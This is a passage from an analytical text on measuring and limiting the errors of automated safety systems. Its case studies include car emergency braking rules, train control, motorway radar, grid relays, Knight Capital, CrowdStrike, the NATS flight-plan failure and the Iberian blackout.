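Carmakers objected that these requirements would cause more needless braking. Toyota argued that a system cannot predict what the driver ahead intends to do. The carmakers' trade association calculated that in one test where a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, the system would have about 0.35 seconds to react. A driver behind could not respond that quickly and might hit the braking car.

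NHTSA replied that the carmakers had no data showing that needless braking would increase, and its analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same. That assumption favors the rule, because any increase would reduce the rule's benefits. But the estimated benefits are 17 to 21 times the costs, so extra needless braking would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the rule did more harm than good.

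The carmakers also asked that cars be allowed to touch the target at up to about 6 mph, which would let systems brake later. The regulator refused because it estimated that, for pedestrians alone, this would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 34 more moderate or serious ones and one more death each year.

On November 24, 2026, the regulator proposed to delay the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal to tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The regulator also asked the public for data on needless braking, which was missing in 2024. The 2029 deadline stands until the regulator finalizes the change. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking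 Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary.

### Who bears the cost of each error

With a defibrillator, missed rhythms and needless shocks harm the same patient. The MADIT-RIT trial could therefore compare the settings overall by counting deaths from any cause, without first deciding how many needless shocks were as bad as one missed rhythm.

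With automatic emergency braking (AEB), failing to brake may kill a pedestrian, while braking needlessly may injure the driver behind. Even complete data would not settle how to weigh one person's risk against another's. The company that sets the threshold also bears only some of the harm. Its customers complain about needless braking and may demand a recall, but if the system fails to brake for a pedestrian, people are likely to blame the driver.

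As an invented example, suppose needless braking does 1 unit of harm and hitting a pedestrian does 99. Counting all the harm, the system should brake when the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. If the carmaker bears all the harm from needless braking but only 9 of the 99 units from a collision, its best threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Its system would then not brake when the probability is between 1% and 10%, even though braking would reduce the total expected harm. A regulator that counts only the crashes AEB prevents would set the threshold too low.

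### When users switch the protection off

Needless actions do further harm if they lead people to disable the system, because a disabled system misses every danger. Suppose a sensitive setting catches 95% of dangers, but its needless actions annoy 20% of users so much that they switch it off. Across all users, it catches 76%. A less sensitive setting that catches 85% of dangers, and is switched off by only 2% of users, catches 83% overall. The cost-based rule will therefore set the threshold too low if N omits this lost protection.

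This happens even with defibrillators. In the registry of the newer type, one patient had all of the device's treatment turned off because of an inappropriate shock, and so still carried the device but was no longer protected by it.

Evidence about AEB is more reassuring. Volkswagen gave NHTSA data on more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where drivers may switch the system off. Drivers switched it off on fewer than 0.005% of 12 million trips. Volkswagen and the carmakers' trade association argued that an off switch would therefore do little harm and would help in unusual situations, such as driving on a racetrack. NHTSA answered that American roads and driving habits differ, and kept its ban on a control whose only purpose is to disable AEB. The European cars also met a less demanding standard than the new American one. If stricter requirements cause more needless braking, the Volkswagen figures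 may understate how many American drivers would use an off switch.

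## Counting the failures of train, motorway and power-grid protection

Nobody has counted how often American cars brake needlessly, so regulators and carmakers still argue about it. Rail, motorway and power-grid operators have kept records of their protective systems for years, but the records cover different things, and most omit at least one fact an outsider would want to know.

### What to write down

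An operator needs five figures for each period: the number of demands, correct actions, missed actions and needless actions, and the time the system was out of service. The system's log lists every action, so someone can examine each one and decide whether it was correct or needless. Missed actions, like the undetected frauds in the bank example, have to be counted from a separate source, such as camera footage, a second sensor or accident reports. The number of demands also depends on that source, because it is the sum of the correct and missed actions.

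Outages belong in the record because people still need protection while the system is off. Suppose 100 demands occur in a year, 5 of them during outages, and the system acts correctly on 90 of the other 95. An operator who ignores the outages will report a success rate of about 95%, but the system protected people in only 90% of the demands.

### How American trains calculate when to brake

Positive train control (PTC), the American system, is meant to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into work zones and movement through wrongly set switches. It continuously checks a train's speed against the distance to the next place where the train must stop or slow down, whereas Britain's TPWS checks speed at fixed points.

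A simplified version of the calculation uses the train's speed v, the time t before the brakes take effect, and the rate a at which they then slow the train.

Stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

A freight train at 50 mph covers 22.4 metres a second. If its brakes take effect after 10 seconds and then slow it by 0.2 metres per second every second, it needs about 1,470 metres to stop. On a 1% downhill slope, gravity cancels almost half of the braking and the distance grows to about 2,670 metres.

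Repeating this for every speed produces the braking curve, which gives, for each distance from the target, the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time. The curve determines when the onboard computer warns the driver and when it brakes. Braking performance varies with the load, the weather and the condition of the brakes, so designers add a safety margin. As with any threshold, there is a trade-off, because a wider margin makes an overrun less likely but also stops more trains whose drivers would have braked in time.

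### The 154 preventable accidents

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) first recommended a positive train control (PTC) system after two commuter trains collided in 1969. Over the next five decades, it investigated 154 accidents that PTC could have prevented. These accidents killed 305 people and injured 6,883, according to figures from board member Jennifer Homendy reported in *Railroads dramatically reduced collisions in decades leading up to PTC implementation* (DiVito, 2021).

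This count was a strong argument for installing PTC, but it doesn't measure how well PTC works. Main-line collisions had been falling for decades, from 244 in 1975 to 79 in 2005, 19 in 2015 and 4 in 2020, according to federal data cited by DiVito. Most of that fall came before railroads finished putting PTC into operation in December 2020. Ron Batory, then head of the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), gave some of the credit to better training and stricter operating practices.

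Deciding which accidents were preventable also takes judgement. The FRA classed a fatal rear-end collision in Arizona in 2018 as preventable by PTC, but Batory cited it as a type that future versions should be able to prevent. Installation work led to another accident that year at Cayce, South Carolina, where an Amtrak train hit a freight train while the signals were off so that workers could fit PTC equipment. Two crew members died.

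US law now requires railroads to report to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) every quarter on positive train control (PTC). They must count how often PTC failed to start before a journey, how often someone switched it off during one and how often it malfunctioned. They also report attempted starts, the train-miles that PTC covered and "intended enforcements", the times it correctly stopped or slowed a train. The FRA's *Repealing a Redundant Reporting Requirement* (2025) removed a duplicate rule for twice-yearly reports but kept the quarterly ones, though the agency may later require them less often.

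### How often PTC stops trains needlessly

The most detailed public estimate comes from a study for the FRA, *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* (Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues, 2026). The project ran from 2018 to 2021, and its data end in October 2020, before installation was complete. The study took events from the railroads' help-desk records and estimated their effects with a model of train traffic.

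| Railroad | Needless stops per million train-miles | Share of operating time with PTC active |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 329 | 99.48% |
| **B** | 464 | 99.75% |
| **C** | 139 | 99.87% |
| **D** | 126 | 99.89% |
| **All four, weighted by traffic** | 183 | 99.79% |

The combined figure works out to about one needless stop every 5,500 train-miles. The industry's earlier goal was no more than one false brake application per million train-miles, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the study also counts other stops that PTC causes. For example, a train may stop because a trackside unit has stopped transmitting and the train has to treat the signal ahead as red.

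Faults in the onboard software caused the largest share of needless stops, but crews could usually recover from these quickly. Hardware faults caused the largest share of the time without protection. Crews can seldom repair equipment on the way, so they have to switch off positive train control and continue at reduced speed. Human errors, such as mistakes in operating the system, caused the most delay. Total delay was only about eight hours per 100,000 train-miles, which lowered average speed by 0.2%.

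The definition of a needless stop affects these results. When the researchers modelled human errors as 2.5 times rarer, the delay fell by more than 18% but the number of needless stops did not change. The count therefore seems to exclude stops caused by crew errors.

The choice of denominator matters too. Railroad B's trips were shorter than the other railroads'. If a crew makes one mistake per trip, a railroad with 30-mile trips will have three times as many mistakes per mile as one with 90-mile trips, although its crews are no worse. Trip length explains only part of Railroad B's poor result, because it also had more equipment faults and operator errors than usual at the time.

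Seven railroads supplied help-desk records, but only four sets were complete enough to use. Staff typed many entries as free text, and the railroads had different rules for what counted as an event. At Railroad A, more than 30% of events in early 2020 had no identified cause. Vieira and colleagues concluded that the data were too poor to support a fully reliable plan for improvements, and recommended collecting them automatically from the equipment.

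None of the study's main measures counts missed actions. The 99.79% figure is the share of time PTC was active, and an active system can still fail to stop a train.

### Fort Totten: a train the system did not detect

On June 22, 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The Metro's automatic train control system relied on track circuits to locate trains.

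In a track circuit, a transmitter sends an electrical signal along the rails of a section of track to a receiver. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and the signal no longer reaches the receiver, so the system treats the section as occupied. A broken wire has the same effect. The usual failure is therefore a needless stop, which is why engineers regard the design as fail-safe.

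At Fort Totten, the equipment began to produce a false signal that reached the receiver by another route. The system registered the section as empty while a train was standing in it and kept commanding the following train to proceed. The NTSB reported in 2010 that technicians had replaced part of this circuit five days before the crash. The circuit had failed to detect trains since then, but they had passed through without a collision.

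Each of those trains was a missed detection that the Metro could have counted. Trains pass through track sections in order, so if a train disappears from the record between two sections, the circuit between them has probably failed. Soon after the crash, the NTSB urged the Metro to check for such disappearances automatically and in real time. After two near-collisions in 2005, Metro engineers had devised a better circuit test, but the NTSB found that the Metro had not put it into regular use.

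### The monitor inside a traffic-light cabinet

Traffic lights in the United States have a separate device, called a conflict monitor, to catch a similar kind of hidden fault. It sits in the same roadside cabinet as the controller that selects which lights to turn on. The monitor measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps and compares it with a stored list of the traffic movements that may safely have a green light together.

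If two conflicting directions have a green light for more than about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller and makes the lights flash. Depending on the junction, drivers then see flashing red on every approach, which means stop and take turns, or flashing yellow on the main road and flashing red on the side road. The lights usually keep flashing until a technician finds the fault and resets the monitor.

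The monitor measures what reaches the lamps, whatever the controller ordered, so it can catch a stuck switch or a software error. It cannot detect a mistake in its own list of permitted greens, so if a technician sets the list to allow two conflicting greens, the monitor will let both show. A city that counts only the times its lights went to flashing will include the faults the monitor caught and its false alarms, but miss the conflicts it failed to catch.

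### Stopped vehicles on England's motorways

About 10% of England's main road network is "smart" motorway, which uses electronic signs to manage traffic. Some stretches have no hard shoulder, so a car that breaks down may stop in a lane of moving traffic. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs the network, installed radar on these stretches to detect stopped vehicles.

The rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), also monitors National Highways. Its *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2022) describes what happens when the radar detects a stopped vehicle. The system alerts a control room and automatically displays "Report of obstruction" on signs before the spot. An operator then checks the cameras. Only the operator can take the more disruptive step of closing the lane, by setting a red X above it, and send a traffic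 officer. A false detection therefore does little harm, because the system only displays a warning on its own. The system is also meant to suppress alerts when traffic is moving at 40 mph or less, to avoid producing too many in slow traffic.

National Highways set three main targets for the radar. It should detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles (its recall), fewer than 15% of its alerts should be false (a precision above 85%), and it should raise an alert within 20 seconds. The company told the regulator that the targets partly reflected what the technology could do at the time.

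An 80% detection rate would be very low for an industrial interlock. The radar could miss 1 stopped vehicle in 5, while even the lowest safety integrity level allows no more than 1 failure in 10 demands. But the radar supplements cameras, patrols and drivers' calls. National Highways estimated that meeting the targets would halve the risk from a vehicle stopped in a live lane.

| Test round | Sites tested | Stopped vehicles detected | Alerts that were false | Average time to alert |
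|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | | At least 80% | Under 15% | 20 seconds or less |
| **2022** | 17 | 67.5% | 74.8% | 47.6 seconds |
| **2023, new method** | 21 | 89% | 6% | 12.2 seconds |
| **2024** | 12 | 86% | 6% | 12.9 seconds |
| **2025** | 25 | 85% | 5% | 16.2 seconds |

In 2022 the motorway radar missed all three of its performance targets, and three in four of its alerts were false. National Highways had finished the installation six months early, which the regulator said left it little opportunity to learn from the first sites. False alerts slowed the operators, who classified fewer than 70% of alerts within 90 seconds, against a target of 95%. The message signs were working only 90% of the time, so the radar could detect a vehicle correctly without drivers seeing a warning.

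### A software fix and a new way of counting

National Highways changed the radar's software in the first half of 2023, partly to filter out repeated alerts from queuing traffic. It also changed how it measured the results. The Office of Rail and Road's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2023) describes both changes.

To test the radar, staff compare its alerts with 24 hours of recorded camera footage from each site. Often the nearest camera was pointing elsewhere at the time, so the footage does not show when a vehicle stopped or whether one did. The 2022 figures assumed the worst case for these events. The new method excluded them, which removed 3,286 of 3,850 alerts, or 85%. The trade magazine Highways pointed out that the old method was known to give lower scores.

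The regulator asked National Highways to prove that the radar itself had improved. The company analysed data from three sites before and after the software change, and performance improved on all three measures with both methods. This is good evidence that the fix worked at those sites, but it does not show how much of the national improvement came from the new method. The regulator's report did not include the underlying figures, and Highways asked to see them. Regulator staff who visited a control room also saw far fewer false alerts than they had the year before.

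Leaving out uncertain cases does not bias the measured detection rate if the radar performs equally well on them. National Highways later examined footage of excluded events from five sites tested in 2023 and all 12 tested in 2024, and found similar detection rates. The Office of Rail and Road's *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, published in 2025, reports this result and says that an independent review, which National Highways commissioned, judged the method statistically sound.

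A subtler problem was that the 2023 report described the 564 remaining cases as alerts. A detection rate has to include vehicles that stopped without causing an alert, and a sample of only alerts contains none. According to Highways, the regulator's next report corrected the description, and the cases were stopped vehicles. The percentages stayed the same, but readers of the 2023 report had reason to doubt that they measured detection.

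Most of these vehicles had stopped in emergency lay-bys, and only 112 were in live lanes, where the danger is greatest. The radar detected 89% of each group. With only 112 cases, the true rate for live lanes could plausibly be between about 83% and 95%, so the radar probably met the target there.

### What the newer motorway figures leave out

The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) gives the latest results. The radar detected 786 of the 926 vehicles that stopped during the tests, and 88% of those 786 triggered an alert within 20 seconds. Of all 926 vehicles, including the 140 that the radar missed, about 75% triggered an alert within that time.

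An average can also hide slow alerts. National Highways' technical requirement is that the time to detect "shall not exceed 20 seconds", which Highways reads as a limit on every detection. A system that detects nine vehicles in 5 seconds each and a tenth in 2 minutes averages 16.5 seconds, so it passes a test based on the average.

Performance also varies between sites, which national figures don't show. In 2024, four of the 12 sites tested detected too few vehicles, and the worst failed to detect nearly a third. In 2025, the 25 sites missed 13 of their 75 individual targets. The stretch of the M1 between junctions 13 and 16 has missed the detection target three years running, with detection rates of 76%, 69% and 76%.

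Such results are hard to interpret because each test lasts a day and covers few vehicles. The M1 figure for 2025 comes from 29 stops. A radar that truly detected 80% of vehicles would score that low or lower in about 36% of tests of this size, so one failure means little, though three in a row are more worrying. National Highways attributed the first two to separate equipment faults, which it says it repaired. The regulator has recommended larger samples, and the company is trying out software that could find stopped vehicles in much more footage.

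The radar was working 98.7% of the time in 2025, but this figure should also be read with caution. During roadworks from 2024 to early 2025, National Highways deliberately switched off equipment at many sites and took other precautions there. An equipment outage on the M62 lasted 28 days, according to GB News' *Tech failures on major motorways caused huge delays last year*, but an outage like that may barely change a national average.

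Working equipment may also fail to do its job. In 2023 the regulator noted that National Highways had no reliable way to tell when growing vegetation had blocked a radar's view. The motorways' speed cameras were available 98.1% of the time in 2025, but a fault came to light that year that had led to some drivers wrongly facing speeding penalties.

### Protective relays on the power grid

When lightning strikes a power line or a tree touches it, a very large current can flow and damage equipment. A protective relay detects the fault and opens circuit breakers to disconnect the line, usually within about a tenth of a second.

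One common type, the distance relay, divides the voltage on the line by the current. The result, called impedance, is roughly proportional to the length of line between the relay and the fault. A short circuit makes the impedance drop sharply, and if it falls below a set value, the relay trips the breakers. Relays further away act as a backup after a short delay, but they disconnect a larger part of the grid.

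The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, uses the term misoperation for three kinds of error: failing to trip, tripping too slowly and tripping unnecessarily. The misoperation rate is the number of these errors divided by the number of times protection systems operated. According to NERC's annual reports, the rate for North America was roughly 7% to 8% in the late 2010s.

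WECC, the organisation that oversees grid reliability in the western region, published newer figures in its *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026). It counted 53 misoperations among 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Incorrect settings caused 17 of the misoperations, faulty relays caused 11, and mistakes that staff left behind after working on the equipment caused 10. People therefore caused at least as many misoperations as worn or broken parts did.

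WECC considered 4.3% a good result and rated the indicator green. But six of the 53 misoperations were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault, more than in a typical quarter. WECC regards these as more serious than unnecessary trips because the fault stays on the grid longer and distant relays have to clear it. The overall rate counts all misoperations equally, so it can improve even if the more serious ones increase.

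In the six serious errors, the relays failed or were slow to act when needed. If nearly all of the other operations were correct responses to faults, this happened roughly 6 times in 1,200, or 0.5%. WECC does not publish this rate, but it is more useful for judging protection than the 4.3% rate, which consists mostly of needless actions.

### What the misoperation rate leaves out

The misoperation rate depends partly on the weather. Suppose a region has 50 misoperations among 1,000 operations in a calm quarter, a rate of 5%. A stormy quarter brings 500 more faults, and the relays clear all of them correctly. The rate falls to 3.3%, although the relays are no better and made just as many errors.

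The rate also leaves out failures that a backup covers. NERC judges all the protection for a piece of equipment together, so if one relay fails and another trips the breaker in time, the event does not count as a misoperation. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the equipment was protected, but it doesn't show when the equipment has lost its backup. Under this standard, a failure of one of Salem's reactor breakers would not have counted each time the other opened.

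The figures also leave out relays that have failed but have not yet had to respond to a fault. They do not reflect the severity of the consequences, so an unnecessary trip that nobody notices counts the same as one that contributes to a cascading blackout. In the quarter when WECC rated relay performance green, a large disturbance in Wyoming and South Dakota turned several of its other indicators red. WECC does not state on its dashboard that relays caused the disturbance, but the contrast shows why a misoperation rate is a poor summary of grid safety.

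### Three denominators and who checks them

| | Trains | Motorway radar | Power-grid relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the main figure counts** | Needless stops per million train-miles | Detections per stopped vehicle, and false alerts per alert | Errors of all kinds per operation |
| **What it is useful for** | Estimating disruption to traffic | Estimating recall and precision | Following one region's errors over time |
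| **What can distort it** | Length of trips, rules for what is needless | Small samples, excluded footage | Weather, mix of serious and minor errors |
| **Who produces the data** | Railroads | National Highways | Companies that own the relays |
| **Who examines them** | The FRA and its researchers | The regulator ORR | WECC and NERC |

These figures cannot be used to rank the three systems. Converting between a rate of 4.3% per operation and a rate of 183 per million train-miles would require knowing how many times the systems needed to act. Only the motorway tests identify those occasions independently of the system's own alerts, so only they measure missed actions directly. However, they cover just one day a year at each site, because checking the footage takes so much work.

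In all three cases, the organisation that runs the equipment also produces the basic data. Railroad staff decide what caused a stop, and a relay's owner decides whether a trip was correct. Outsiders can check the arithmetic, but they usually have to accept those decisions unless they can see the original logs or footage.

Outside scrutiny did make a difference on the motorways. *Highways* had raised doubts about the radar before the regulator's 2022 report, and says that National Highways at first denied there was a problem, including to members of Parliament. The regulator then published the poor results by site or region, asked for the same data under both methods, and made the company report how many alerts came within 20 seconds. Each step was possible because National Highways had kept the footage, so someone else could recount.

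## Limiting how far one error can spread

Counting each error as a separate event works fairly well for human slips, because a clerk who mistypes a payment overpays one person and probably gets the next payment right. But a program with a faulty rule overpays everyone whose case meets the same conditions, on every computer that runs it, until somebody notices and stops it.

### Estimating the loss

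The loss from a repeated error is roughly:

Loss = actions per minute × harm per action × minutes until someone stops it

Suppose a program pays 100 claims a minute, a new fault adds $50 to each, and staff notice after three hours. The loss is 100 claims × 180 minutes × $50, or $900,000. A clerk who made the same mistake 10 times an hour would lose $1,500 in the same three hours.

Halving any of the three factors halves the loss, so an operator can start with whichever is easiest to limit. The formula also shows how low to set the limit. If the agency will accept a loss of $9,000 from one fault and needs 30 minutes to notice it, the program may make no more than 6 payments a minute. If the program has to make 100 a minute, the agency must catch the fault within 1.8 minutes. People can't do that reliably, so the agency would need an automatic check.

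### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trades

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. In late July 2012 it installed a new version for a trading scheme that the New York Stock Exchange would open on August 1. The new version reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

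A technician mistakenly copied the new version to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to process customers' orders with Power Peg. Because Power Peg had no working count, it kept sending new orders after the original ones were complete. Staff soon saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly find its source. They removed the new version from the seven servers that had it, which made the problem worse because those servers then ran Power Peg too.

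Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If the trading had stopped after one minute, Knight would probably have lost less than $10 million, because a firm can sell a small holding without moving the price much. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares were accumulating, but nothing stopped the trading when the account passed it. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

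The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. On August 1 the router produced about 19,000 trades for each customer order, so even a crude comparison would have caught the fault. Such a check needs to run outside the program it limits, because a change to the program can disconnect a check inside it, as happened to Power Peg's own count.

Knight had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could make similar errors. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its rule on brokers' access to the markets (SEC, 2013).

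### CrowdStrike: an update that reached everyone at once

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. To keep up with new attacks, the company frequently sends customers files of suspicious patterns for the software to detect.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure of July 19, 2024 to the definition of a new type of pattern, which had 21 fields when the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for months because the tests and the first releases accepted anything in the 21st field. The July file specified what that field had to contain, so the software tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

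An automated check had approved the file after comparing it with the written definition, which had 21 fields, but the check never ran the file in the software that customers used. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied on this check, a test from March and four earlier successful releases. None of those releases had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that it would work.

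CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it disabled 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had received it kept crashing before they could download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. It took ten days for about 99% of the usual number of computers to come back online.

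If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of these computers and waited an hour before sending it to the rest, the file would have disabled about 85,000. The company already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to pattern files, which CrowdStrike classed as data, not code. It now releases these files in stages too and gives customers some control over when they arrive.

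Releasing an update in stages helps only if the fault can appear in the first group while someone is watching. Knight installed its router update in stages over several days, but the orders that would use the new version did not begin until August 1, so all the servers had their first real test that morning. Similarly, a fault that appears only at the end of the month could go unnoticed in a staged release that takes a week.

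Waiting is also risky because customers in the later groups go without protection against the newest attacks, and some attacks spread within minutes. A security company may need a faster route for emergencies, but even that route can begin with a small group of computers.

### UK air traffic control: a safe shutdown with a high cost

At 8:32 a.m. on August 28, 2023, a public holiday, Britain's air traffic company NATS received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how NATS's software handled the plan.

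The software had to find where the flight would enter and leave British airspace. It identified the entry point correctly. For the exit, it looked for a point that was also in the airline's original plan and chose DVL, the code for Deauville in France. In the original plan, however, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the flight appeared to leave British airspace long before it entered.

The software treated this as a sign of corrupt data and shut itself down so that controllers would not receive false information. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software and also shut down, within about 20 seconds in all. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which protected it against a power cut or a broken computer but not against a common-cause failure like this one.

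NATS reported no safety incidents as a result. But staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the software processed about 800 an hour at busy times, so NATS had to restrict flights. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled. The review panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

In terms of the loss formula, one action caused nearly all the harm because it stopped the whole service. The panel concluded that the system should have been better able to set aside a plan it could not process. NATS objected that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. A counter would deal with much of this difficulty. The software could send a single bad plan to a person and carry on, then shut down if several more failed within a few minutes.

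Testing in June 2024 further weakened NATS's objection by showing that the 2018 version of the software had a check that would have let it send this flight plan to a person and keep working. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, dropped the check when it rewrote much of the software in 2021, and NATS had never known about it.

NATS also pointed out that the system had processed over 15 million plans without meeting this combination of circumstances. By the 3/n rule, that record shows only that such a failure probably happens less than once in 5 million plans. The system handled roughly 3 million plans a year, so the record is compatible with a shutdown every 20 months. The evidence is actually weaker than this, because many of the 15 million plans went through the version that still had the check.

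A backup with different software might have kept working. NATS uses such backups for its radar and for radio contact with aircraft, but considered them too expensive for flight plans. A cheaper improvement would be to stop the backup from processing an input that had just shut down the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this.

### The Iberian blackout: disconnections that caused more disconnections

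The loss formula assumes that errors happen at a steady rate, but on April 28, 2025, each automatic action on the Spanish power grid made the next one more likely.

Generators disconnect themselves when the voltage is high enough to damage their equipment. But many generators help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When one of these disconnects, the voltage rises for the others.

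The times below come from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the official findings by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **12:32:00** | Voltage begins to rise in many parts of the Spanish grid |
| **12:32:57** | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
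| **12:33:16** | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, a loss of 727 MW |
| **12:33:17 to 12:33:18** | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, a loss of 928 MW |
| **12:33:19** | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| **12:33:21** | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| **12:33:24** | The last link to France disconnects and the collapse is complete |

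More than 50 million people lost power, some for 16 hours. Emergency systems in both countries disconnected customers automatically, as designed, but their designers had mainly planned for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers does little to lower high voltage and can make it worse, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise voltage.

A simple model shows why a cascade like this can be sudden. Suppose each disconnection causes r more on average. If r is below 1, one disconnection leads to a total of 1 / (1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the total has no limit in this model, and the cascade can continue until everything is disconnected. A grid can therefore lose most of its safety margin with little visible effect and then collapse after one more small change.

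The official investigation found several conditions that would have raised r in Spain. Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts for short periods, but some generators had to stay connected only up to that voltage. Some plants had protection set to trip below the required voltage or without the delay needed to let a brief spike pass. Most renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less whenever their output fell.

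A lack of automation also contributed. Spain had shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. About 58% of this capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The expert panel recommended controlling the reactors automatically and checking generators' protection settings. It also wanted grid operators to investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, when a wrong setting does little harm and is easier to correct.

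ENTSO-E stresses that no single cause explains the blackout. The disconnections at Granada and Badajoz may each have protected local equipment, and such trips would count as correct in a misoperation rate if they followed the rules. The danger was that so many plants responded to the same voltage in the same way.

### Stopping the system and working without it

At Knight, staff tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A stop control should cut off the system's actions without requiring anyone to understand the fault first, and staff should test it regularly. Nobody had ever connected the emergency stop button at Buncefield, which a test would have revealed.

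Restarting a system can also repeat the fault. At NATS, the Los Angeles flight plan stayed at the front of the queue, so every time engineers reconnected the software, it received the same plan and shut down again. Anyone who halts an automated system, including an AI agent halfway through a task, needs to know what it will do first when it restarts.

NATS took nearly six hours to resume automatic processing and spent most of that time reaching the right people. The first engineer rebooted the software at 8:59. A more specialised engineer, on call at home, could not do the full restart from there and reached the site at 11:47. NATS did not speak to the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, until 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. The supplier estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

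Meanwhile, the manual fallback could handle less than a tenth of the normal load. The control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for entering plans, and staff at the other centre, Prestwick, had not been trained to enter complete ones. NATS calculated that about 200 more staff could provide 80% of the software's capacity during the busiest seven months, for £10.75 million a year. Hiring them would be worth the cost only if it prevented a failure as expensive as the one in 2023 every seven to nine years. NATS had suffered another major failure in December 2014, so cost alone did not settle the question. But NATS also warned that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors, and the panel accepted that the expansion was not justified.

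The panel recommended cheaper measures, such as having suitable engineers on site at busy times and holding regular rehearsals with airlines and airports. Rehearsals can reveal problems that are hard to see in a written plan. During the failure, for example, the telephone conference system that NATS used to brief airlines could not handle the number of callers. In Spain, several attempts to restart parts of the grid without outside power were unsuccessful, and some generators and local network companies lost their voice communications. The expert panel there called for realistic restart tests at least every three years.

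### Testing automatic halts on stock markets

Stock exchanges use automatic halts, known as circuit breakers, to suspend trading when prices move too far. American exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987. The pause is meant to give traders time to check the news and find money to buy with.

A five-second trading halt seems to have worked during the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices fell very fast for no obvious reason. The Chicago exchange that trades futures on the S&P 500 share index automatically paused trading in them. US regulators found that selling pressure eased during the pause and that prices stabilised when trading resumed. The pause did not cover individual shares, and some of those briefly traded for a cent.

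China had a much worse experience with circuit breakers. Its exchanges began using one on January 4, 2016, based on an index of 300 large companies.

| | United States, in 2020 | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| **First halt** | 15 minutes after a 7% fall | 15 minutes after a 5% move |
| **Second halt** | 15 minutes after a 13% fall | Rest of the day after a 7% move |
| **Third halt** | Rest of the day after a 20% fall | None |

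The Chinese market reached both limits on the first day and again on January 7, when the exchanges closed for the day after less than 15 minutes of actual trading. The authorities suspended the mechanism that evening. The securities regulator said the mechanism had produced a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell before a halt stops them and so bring the halt closer. The two limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to do it at once.

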